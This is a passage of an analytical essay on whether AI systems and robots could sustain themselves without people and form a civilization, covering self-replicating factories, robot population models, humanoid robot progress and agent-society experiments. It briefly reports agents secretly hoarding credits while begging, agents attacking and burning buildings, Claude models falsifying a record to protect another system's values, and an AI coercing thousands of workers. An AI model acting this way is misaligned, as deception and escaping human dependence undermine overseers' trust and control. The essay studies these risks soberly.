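In the summer of 1980, the NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara tried to fill some of these gaps by considering how an automatic factory on the Moon might build copies of itself. The team proposed sending a "seed" factory of 100 tons, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would make and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components each year, enough for a second factory.

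If every factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, which the team counted as twenty calendar years. Freitas and Gilbreath call the team's figures crude estimates, meant as a proof of principle. The team allowed about three tons for electronics-making equipment, which seems very little compared with a modern chip factory.

The team's most useful idea for judging premise 4 is closure, the share of a production system's parts, energy and know-how that the system can supply itself. A factory with complete closure can make enough of every part it contains, fast enough, and can power and direct the work without outside help.

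Making a missing part may require machines that contain other parts the factory can't make. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, the machines needed to make them contain 500 new kinds, and the machines that make those contain another 250. If each round keeps adding half as many new kinds as the one before, the list ends at 2,000 kinds. If each round adds nine-tenths as many, the list grows to 10,000. If each round adds at least as many as the last, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve closure. The list can end, because people and machines on Earth already make all the machines there are. But the team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

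Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that particular systems could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. People on Earth would send the rest, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers called these "vitamin parts" because the factory would need them only in small amounts.

The last few per cent of closure also require much more raw material. The team calculated how much lunar soil different systems would have to process to obtain the chemical elements they needed. More than 90 per cent closure would take between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Complete closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, but 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in an estimate based on American industry. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent of the material.

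This makes sense on the Moon while somebody on Earth can send the missing parts. It would not help the machines if everyone on Earth had died. Percentages by weight also understate the problem, because a robot can't move without its processor, which is a tiny fraction of its weight. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised a more recent plan for lunar industry in his newsletter. The plan has six generations of manufacturing, beginning with gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the sixth would make all its electronics locally.

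AI systems on Earth would have some advantages over a lunar seed. They would inherit mines, factories, spare parts and scrap, so they would not have to build an industry from 100 tons of equipment. They could also redesign their hardware around simpler parts. A cruder chip would run fewer or slower copies of a model, but a much smaller industry might be able to make it. AI could also supply some of the know-how that the 1980 team considered getting from supervisors on Earth, though the physical work would probably be a harder problem.

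### When a robot population grows

Even a population that can make every part it needs will shrink if its members wear out faster than they replace one another. Suppose a robot's labour yields *b* new robots a year and the robot lasts *L* years. Over its life, it leaves on average

R = bL

new robots. The population grows if R is greater than 1 and declines if R is less than 1. If b is 0.3, a robot that lasts 5 years leaves 1.5 successors, whereas one that lasts 3 years leaves only 0.9. If robots are equally likely to fail at any age, a population of five-year robots doubles about every 7 years and a population of three-year robots halves about every 21 years. Another six months of life would raise R for the three-year robots to 1.05 and turn their decline into slow growth.

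The value of b has to account for all the work behind a new robot, including mining the metal and generating the electricity. It also falls when robots do other work. If the five-year robots spent a third of their working time repairing power stations and data centres, b would drop to 0.2 and R to exactly 1. An industry that has only just reached Cotra's "adequacy" may therefore still be dying out, because it can produce things without people but not enough of them to replace what it loses.

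Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, use a more general version of this condition. They distinguish direct growth, in which human-run industry makes androids (humanoid robots), from replicative growth, in which androids help to make more androids. They also allow each android's productivity to change as the population grows. Productivity might rise because a larger population can specialise, or fall because materials become scarce. In their formula, the androids' own production outpaces their losses when

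bL × e^(Ka) > 1

where *a* is the number of androids in billions and *K* measures how the size of the population affects productivity. If K is zero, this is the same as R > 1.

The model has four regimes. At first, human-run factories make almost all the androids. Next, androids contribute noticeably to production, but less than human-run industry does. In the third regime, androids can sustain their own numbers, but their productivity falls as their population grows, so the population levels off. In the fourth, productivity holds steady or rises, and the population grows until some limit outside the model stops it.

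If K were −0.1, the five-year robots would be in the third regime, and their population would settle at about 4.1 billion. If K were +0.1, a population of three-year robots would decline if it were smaller than about 1.05 billion and grow if it were larger. So robots that could not multiply from a small start might sustain themselves if people built enough of them.

Zaccone and colleagues mainly wanted to know when androids might outnumber people. They started from estimates of 10,000 androids in 2025 and a billion in 2050, the second being a market forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley. They assumed that the human population would follow the United Nations' median projection regardless of what androids did. If human-run manufacturing continued on its fitted path, there would be about 4 billion androids and 10.2 billion people in 2100. To match the human population by then, androids would have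 to add a net 3 per cent a year to their own numbers from 2050, on top of what human-run industry made. If androids lasted ten years and K were zero, this would require an R of 1.3.

The researchers also tried 4,096 combinations of assumptions in which human-run manufacturing stopped once androids began to reproduce. The value of bL needed to match human numbers by 2100 was typically about 2.1, but it ranged from 1.2 to 3.4 in the middle 95 per cent of cases. The lifespan of an android affected the required production rate more than any other assumption, and the number of androids in 2025 had little effect.

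Zaccone and colleagues stress that these calculations describe assumed scenarios, since nobody has yet measured how much androids contribute to making androids. They also say that androids could outnumber people without displacing them. Ten billion androids could still depend on human technicians, whereas a few million might be enough to run a small industry without people. The count leaves out industrial robot arms and AI software, which could do much of the work. For premise 4, the threshold for self-sustaining production matters more than the date in the paper's title.

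### One missing part

The androids paper combines mining, energy, chips, assembly and transport in a single production rate. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that full autonomy would require machines to carry out every step in these linked supply chains. If only people can make one indispensable part, production falls to zero once the stock of that part runs out, however fast the machines make everything else.

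Suppose people disappear and leave behind a million of the five-year robots, along with 10 million control chips that only people knew how to make. Each new robot needs one chip. With b at 0.3, the robots would use the last chip after a little less than 15 years, when they would number about 4.3 million. They could then build no more, and their population would halve about every three and a half years. Salvaging chips from broken robots would postpone the decline, but those chips would eventually fail too, as would the ones in the data centres. Counting the robots would not reveal the coming shortage, since in the twelfth year there would still be more than three times as many as at the start.

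## How close AI systems are to doing without people

Premise 4 is true today, but how reassuring that is depends on how long it stays true. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagreed about this in a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and in the January post that introduced the idea, Cotra wrote that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

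Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly working machines have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and it seemed they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have the robots. Lee suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human helpers held them back. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1 per cent would take.

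Cotra expects less delay in the AI industry, where regulation is light and people like new technology. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate. She doubts that such obstacles would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. This is a fair answer to the example of the lunch robots, which were never likely to make their owners much money, but it is weaker for the cars, because much of that delay came from making them reliable.

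### Bodies, brains and hands

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI that controls them is poor. If so, better AI could make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, particularly their hands.

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at what machines can do when a person controls them remotely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. He adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. So crude hands can do a lot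 of skilled work when they are controlled well. But most of these machines were specialised, and a self-sufficient population would need robots for thousands of different jobs.

The results are less impressive when people steer general-purpose robots, although operators can control them well enough to fold a towel. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson as saying that operators feel almost nothing through the machine, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and work to a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres.

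Brooks thinks the missing sense is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When she tried again with numbed fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Two of the best-known makers, Figure and Tesla, train their humanoids largely on video of people at work, and Brooks doubts that this can teach dexterity. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in a form that kept what mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. He expects to wait more than ten years for the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity. He wrote this in September 2025, so if he is right, Cotra's robots would have a few months at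 most to take over every industry they need. (Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as the makers of humanoids do.)

Robots may not need to copy the human hand. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentioned the argument that robots could combine pressure sensors with other kinds, such as infrared, just as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

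The match experiment also partly supports Cotra, because the woman did light the match. Losing the feeling in her fingertips only slowed her down, since she had a human brain and could still feel with the rest of her hand. AI systems that had the world to themselves would have no customers waiting for them to finish, but they would still have to replace their robots before the robots wore out. In the earlier example, a robot whose labour yielded 0.3 new robots a year had to last a little over three years to replace itself. If it worked at a quarter of the speed, it would have to last more than thirteen years.

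### What humanoid robots do now

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising fast, although counts differ. For 2025, CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) cites about 18,000 from the market research firm IDC, while Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) cites about 13,000 from another firm, Omdia. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100, more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. According to Yeniçağ's Turkish news report *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*, IDC counted about 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and now forecasts 750,000 a year by 2030, up from 510,000 in its April report, *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

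Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if output doubled every year and everyone agreed that the robots were as good as human bodies. IDC's figures for 2025 and 2030 imply that output will slightly more than double each year. At that rate, companies would have made 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036, close to Cotra's date. That is the smallest number Lee mentioned for a robot workforce able to replace people. Lee accepts that growth in manufacturing is fairly predictable once it has begun, but he does not think today's robots count as the beginning, because they cannot do the work.

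The ways buyers use humanoid robots support his view. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* lists IDC's six main areas of use, which include entertainment, scientific research and data collection as well as manufacturing and warehousing. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports a forecast that services and industry will overtake entertainment and research as the main sources of demand over the next five years. Many of the robots are also small. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 that AgiBot, the market leader, shipped in 2025 were full-size.

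Most of the figures on humanoids' performance in factories come from the factories and the robots' makers, who have reason to present them favourably. Even so, the figures are modest. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing factory where about a dozen humanoids load and unload parts. They succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, but each loading takes 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At that speed, a 98 per cent success rate would mean that each robot fails about once every half-hour, and something has to deal with each failure. The robots handled a little over 60,000 parts in a year. If each part took one loading, a skilled worker could have done the same in about 250 hours, or six working weeks.

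The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. The report does not expect humanoids to take on harder work in car manufacturing, such as welding or assembling wiring, for at least eight years. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a prototype for clothing factories that is 20 to 30 per cent as efficient as a person and needs different hands for different steps. Another group of humanoids trained at a car factory, then went back to the laboratory for adjustment.

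These are early trials, and most machines do poorly in early trials. The results are better evidence of how far robots have to go than of how fast they will get there.

### Wear and repair

Lee regards durability as a separate problem from skill. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, the robot has to go back to the factory, which makes it unprofitable however dexterous it is. Brooks reports that no one has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

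Lee concedes that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something". Binder similarly suggests fixing tools directly to a robot's arm so that it never has to grip them.

Researchers also disagree about how cheap robots could become. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse compare them to solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number made. They calculate that if cumulative production of humanoids rose 100,000-fold and costs followed the same curve, the price would drop by 97.5 per cent. A robot that now costs $100,000 would then cost $2,500. Brooks doubts this because engineers can keep shrinking the parts of a chip, but a robot that lifts real loads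 needs real motors and metal (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He thinks today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, so the price might fall by three quarters, to $25,000 in this example.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The average humanoid already costs about $29,600, based on IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. But the bearing factory's robots did only about 250 hours of a worker's labour in a year, whereas Binder's robot would do 8,760. This suggests that price is no longer the main obstacle, and that robots would have to work much faster, break down less and need less help to match that.

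Lee suspects that machines made of steel and plastic may never match bodies that heal themselves. People can build aircraft, but they are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. Cotra thinks very intelligent AI systems might avoid this problem by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, instead of relying on ordinary robots. Lee considers this possible but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has made such a machine, so the question remains open. If Cotra is right, AI systems could stop needing people even if progress in humanoid robots is slow.

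### Chip factories and unwritten knowledge

An AI population would also have to know how to run every industry it relied on. Lee asks us to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. This tacit knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down. It exists in less advanced industries too. The report from 潮新闻 mentions veteran chemical plant workers who can tell what is happening inside a machine from its noise and vibration.

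The knowledge needed to make advanced chips is spread across many companies and countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss and on thousands of other suppliers. Losing the know-how of one essential supplier could halt production at the others.

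Cotra describes two ways AI systems could gain these workers' knowledge. Companies may train the systems to do the workers' jobs, because automating those jobs would be profitable, and the systems would then already have the knowledge. Or AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the jobs badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first answer depends on how much companies would gain by replacing the workers. Advanced chip factories already automate much of their work, including moving silicon wafers between machines. Lee admits that he doesn't know the industry well, but he would expect machines to do most of the routine work already. The remaining people are there partly to repair machines that break down in the middle of the night. Replacing them would save their salaries, but he doubts that it would make the factory much faster. Cotra answers that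 demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC can expand, and Collier adds that a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to build chip factories in America. If skilled workers are the main constraint, a company that could copy their skills would gain far more than their wages. This seems right for TSMC, but as Collier points out, it is less convincing for an obscure supplier of valves or chemicals, because the reward for automating such a company would be smaller.

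The second answer works only if AI systems have enough time to learn from mistakes. The robots in the earlier example had less than 15 years' supply of the control chips that only people knew how to make. If restarting the chip industry took decades, the robots would run out of chips first. AI systems might learn much faster than people, but an experiment in a chip factory takes as long as the machines and chemicals take, whoever runs it.

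### Odd jobs and the number of people needed

Lee's other main doubt is about jobs too rare or awkward to be worth automating. His examples include logging, moving through crawl spaces and climbing poles to replace cables. Companies will usually find it cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person only has to put a box of parts beside it.

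Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks all at once, following the pattern of language models. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, each with its own method, but language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and program at around the same time because their developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Training robots this way is harder because the text already existed, whereas Brooks argues that the equivalent touch data for hands does not.

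Before machines can manage alone, they might manage with a few people. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled workers, who wore cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before it could do without people, if the people put up with it. But he thought the AI would need tens of millions of workers, because the odd jobs left for people are scattered around the world. A person who can free a jammed machine in a Chilean mine can't help at a power station in Poland.

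Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. By Lee's estimate, that number might hardly fall for a long time, even if the work no longer required any expertise. Neither figure is based on a count. The number determines how much protection premise 4 gives. Tens of millions of workers would be very hard to coerce in secret, and a strike by even some of them could stop the machines. If a few thousand were enough, the premise would still be true, but an AI system might find that many volunteers or force that many people to help.

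### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the physical economy could change much faster than Lee expects. They think that once AI can do research, it will speed up technology, including robotics. The change would begin gradually, with AI systems designing robots and directing the people who build them. Later, robots would take over mining, construction and the manufacture of chips and more robots. Factories have always needed human workers, who can't be manufactured. If companies could manufacture robots to do that work, industry could keep doubling, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion.

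If automated factories could each build another in two years, and three-quarters of them did so while the rest made other things, the number of factories would grow by 75 per cent every two years and double about every two and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might eventually double every few months. They note that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week, but they do not claim that industry would grow that fast.

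Binder uses records of actual production to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. He combines the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with figures on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. Such an economy would grow fast mainly because it could reinvest far more of its output. Suppose machines worth 100 produce goods worth 80 a year, and 10 of that goes to replacing worn-out machines. If people consume four-fifths of the output, 6 is left for expansion, and the stock of machines doubles in about 12 years. If nobody consumes anything, 70 is left, and the stock doubles in about 16 months.

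Binder himself calculates that, with the production methods of 2017, the economy would double roughly every year. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. In a later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he allows for methods better suited to machines and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

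The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in four years and again in the next two, and robot production to rise to tens of millions within a few years. This is much faster than Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to enough robots.

But Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, and he says that present systems are not close to this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he writes that the usual forecasts of slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen. His calculation doesn't settle most of the dispute between Cotra and Lee, because they disagree about when robots will be able to do the work. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder similarly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion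 is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Economists have raised other objections. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. On regulation, Binder argues that some country would allow the robots because doing so would soon make it much richer than its rivals. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make machines, but that automating research alone might not be enough. This supports Lee's emphasis on the physical world, because an AI that made brilliant discoveries would still depend on people unless it could also automate the factories.

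One reader of Binder's first instalment thought chips might well be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is very complex and slow to expand, but doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he admitted that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. Another reader suggested that it might be hard to expand production of the most advanced chips quickly but quite feasible for less advanced ones.

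Binder's reply about odd jobs matters for premise 4 because it leaves open that industry might become twenty times as large while depending on people as completely as it does now. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. This is a good argument that growth could be rapid, but if everyone died, the twentieth task would go undone and the whole economy could stop.

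### What would favour one forecast over the other

Robot hands are the first thing to watch. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million. If someone could, the problem would mainly be cost, which mass production might solve. If nobody could at any price, Lee and Brooks would have the better case. A humanoid robot with real dexterity that earned a profit before 2035 would refute Brooks's prediction and remove one of the main objections to Cotra's.

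Shipments alone are a poor guide, because a robot that dances at a trade fair counts as much as one that repairs a pump. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure that AgiBot proposed in October 2026. The measure multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work unaided and by their efficiency relative to a benchmark for the task. With a skilled worker as the benchmark, the bearing factory's dozen robots did the equivalent of about 250 hours of work in a year. A rapid rise in such figures would be better evidence for Cotra's view than a rise in sales, particularly if independent auditors checked the figures and recorded how long robots ran between repairs.

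Lee treats the spread of humanoid robots as the early sign that AI could do without people. If robotics improved quickly and companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people would keep an essential role alongside specialised machines, but he would accept that he had been wrong if even mediocre humanoids spread quickly. Cotra would count any kind of automation that reduced the number of people AI depends on. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robots got no better over the next couple of years at coping with small changes in their surroundings.

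She would also like somebody to map how jobs at TSMC are divided between people and machines, and then do the same for power stations and the rest of the supply chain. If in a few years people still did the night repairs and dealt with unusual faults, Lee's forecast would look better. Cotra's would look better if robots had begun to do that work too, including fixing faults they hadn't been trained for.

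## Whether a self-sustaining AI population would be a civilization

Suppose robots did learn to do the night repairs, and a century after the last person died the power stations, chip factories and data centres were still running. According to premise 5, this would not be a civilization, because a civilization has purposes of its own and tools don't. Whether that is right depends partly on the definition of "civilization", which scholars have never agreed on. The word also carries a judgment of worth. In the colonial period, European powers applied a "standard of civilisation" to decide which states deserved full recognition in international law, and used it to justify seizing the land of peoples who failed to meet it.

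### Three definitions

In a 1950 essay, the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe listed ten signs that distinguished the first cities from earlier villages, including large settlements, full-time craftsmen, taxes, monumental buildings, writing, exact sciences, long-distance trade and a state. Most of these depend on farmers growing more food than they eat, so that other people can do other work.

The political scientist David Wilkinson defines civilizations by their connections rather than their achievements. For him, a civilization is a city-state, or a network of states tightly linked by politics and war, that does not belong to a larger network. Its members need not share a religion or language, and they may hate each other, since states that keep fighting are closely connected.

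The anthropologist Robert Redfield addressed shared purposes in 1953 by distinguishing a society's technical order from its moral order. The technical order holds people together because they are useful to one another or have no choice, and the moral order does so through common convictions about what is right. A grain market belongs mostly to the technical order, and a pilgrimage mostly to the moral order.

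Together, these definitions give a civilization four parts: a division of labour, institutions, knowledge that each generation passes on and adds to, and shared purposes. Childe's list covers the first three, and Wilkinson's networks must include governments that can fight and make treaties. Only Redfield treats shared purposes as central, so the meaning of "civilization" alone does not make premise 5 true.

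A self-sustaining AI population would need a division of labour, because the same machines could not mine quartz and repair turbines a thousand miles away at the same time. But termites also divide their labour, and their colonies are not considered civilizations. One difference is that termites do not accumulate knowledge. An article on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes such "cultural information" as the basis of civilization, as genetic information is the basis of life, and raises the question of whether cultural information could ever continue without genetic information. Books might survive in a sealed library for a thousand years, but for cultural information to continue, something would have to read them and write new ones.

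The theory of cultural evolution that *TerraLingua* (2026) summarises requires accurate transmission, lasting records and new ideas. If each generation lost 1 per cent of what the last one knew and discovered 2 per cent more, its knowledge would grow 2.7-fold in 100 generations. If it lost 5 per cent and discovered 2 per cent, less than a twentieth would remain. Machines have an advantage in transmission because they can copy a trained model exactly, whereas every human child has to learn to read. Agents can also already pass on some of their inventions. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents developed new languages, some of which spread to new agents that could not have constructed them alone.

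### Agents in invented worlds

Institutions are easier to test, because researchers can put agents together and watch what they set up. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed groups of ten to more than a thousand agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes trying to survive together and build an efficient village. They took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept them. When Altera removed the software that let the agents track one another's intentions, the agents took on similar roles and no longer kept them.

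A law required another group of 25 agents to put about a fifth of their belongings into a community chest, and on average they did. Then three more agents campaigned against the tax, the group voted to lower it, and in one run payments fell from 20 to 9 per cent. When Altera left the law unchanged despite the agents' opinions, payments stayed the same, so the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign.

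Altera also placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a joke religion, among 500 agents. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but Altera counted any agent that used words such as "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, and an unbeliever might use those words too.

Altera had supplied the village's goal, the tax and the priests. It acknowledged that its agents lacked strong drives such as survival and curiosity, and that agents trained on human writing could not show how democracy or money might arise from nothing. The agents also built poorly because they could not see, though *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents have since learned to win the game. This borrowing from people matters less to premise 5 than to the study of origins. Machines that outlived people would inherit the same writing, and Rome was still a civilization even though it took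 its alphabet and much of its philosophy from others.

Project Sid's societies lasted a few hours. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents, a constitution and a town hall where agents could propose and vote on changes. Agents that ran out of energy died. The towns differed only in the language models behind the agents.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution |
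|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 15 |

The Grok agents attacked one another, burned buildings and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted, and they died out too. The Claude agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals and committed no theft, violence or arson. However, they approved 98 per cent of the time, so the voting was less like a debate than the number of votes suggests. The researchers also confirmed from the accounts 18 cases in which Claude agents begged for credits while secretly holding some.

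These results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers work for the company that built the platform, used cheaper models, and reported one representative run for each town, though they say that repeated runs ended in broadly similar ways. The experiment is more useful as a reminder that agents can write laws without sustaining a population. No town gained a new member. In the mixed town, the agents passed a proposal to create one called Lux, adopted a welcome protocol, and published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything, but Lux never appeared.

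Agents can develop institutions that nobody built for them, although their surroundings still shape what they do. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), GPT and DeepSeek agents began making loans and trading votes for access to work once access was scarce, although nobody had prescribed an economic strategy. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a population of agents that within days had a chief assigner of tasks, recruiters, mailboxes and conventions for vetoing decisions. But *Artificial Institutions* (2026) attributes such results to agents and institutions together, since the same agents behave differently under different trading rules. Human markets also depend on both people and institutions, which does not make those markets any less real.

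### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, is uncertain evidence of a society forming outside the laboratory. Within days its agents had apparently founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and published manifestos against humanity. But security researchers then found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists found that people could post as any agent.

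*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate how much of the activity people had directed. Agents on the site normally woke on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that regular posting pointed to an agent working alone and irregular posting to a person stepping in. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as influenced by humans (above 1). None of the six most famous phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

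The percentages are less reliable than they look, because Li did not know for certain how much humans were involved with any of the agents. The main check was a shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were directing them. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to the regular agents coming back first. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone are not enough to distinguish human prompting from the agents' own activity.

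Even the activity that looked autonomous was not very social. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which covers 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, found no agents that remained central to the network over time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the forum was a "Potemkin version of human sociality" or a different way of interacting.

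The timing of an agent's posts does not show where its purposes came from. An agent that posted every four hours without help was still following a schedule and a personality description that its owner had probably chosen. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that trading programs interact in large numbers under strict rules but only carry out their firms' strategies, so any society there is a society of firms. They would count a population of agents as a society only if its members had individual objectives, lived under common rules, made their own decisions, and interacted for long enough and in large enough numbers to produce patterns not found in any single member. They think no such society exists yet.

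If the members of a society must have individual objectives, a million robots running copies of one model with one goal would be a single coordinated system rather than a society, even though they might keep every power station on Earth running. A monastery would count as a society partly because its monks could disagree with the abbot.

### Weber's two kinds of rationality

Xie defends something close to premise 5 on the ground that AI has instrumental but not value rationality. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber described instrumental rationality as finding means to one's ends while considering what else those means will cause and which ends matter most. People who act with value rationality do what they believe is right, beautiful or sacred, whatever the consequences. A shopkeeper who gives honest change to keep his customers is instrumentally rational.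 If he would also give it to a stranger who is leaving town for good, because he believes cheating is wrong, he is value-rational. Weber thought most real conduct mixes the two, along with habit and emotion.

A model's conduct can also look value-rational. The Claude models that falsified a record to protect another system's values disobeyed their task for something they had learned to favour. Xie could answer that they acted without conviction, and Weber's definition does require a conscious belief. If language models are not conscious, they therefore lack value rationality by definition. But the claim is then about consciousness, and it leaves open whether machines could run honest courts and keep hospitals open.

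It is also doubtful that a civilization needs value rationality to keep going. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber argued that religious conviction helped create modern capitalism, but that once capitalism rested on machinery, it no longer needed that conviction. People had to work whether or not they felt called to. In Redfield's terms, the technical order continued after part of the moral order that built it was gone. Xie could fairly reply that Weber's factory workers still had families, churches and political causes, so their society had not lost its values altogether.

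### Borrowed values

A critic of premise 5 can also argue that values learned from human texts can be a machine's own. Children learn honesty from parents, teachers and stories, and it becomes theirs when it governs what they do. Even Heylighen accepts that language models absorb human values from text. If machines kept healing, judging and composing because they had learned to value these activities, they might be continuing civilization much as later generations of humans do.

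Such values may not last. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the town where they lived only with one another, compared with 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. People also behave better in good company, but a population of machines would have only other machines for company, and later models would learn increasingly from what earlier ones had written.

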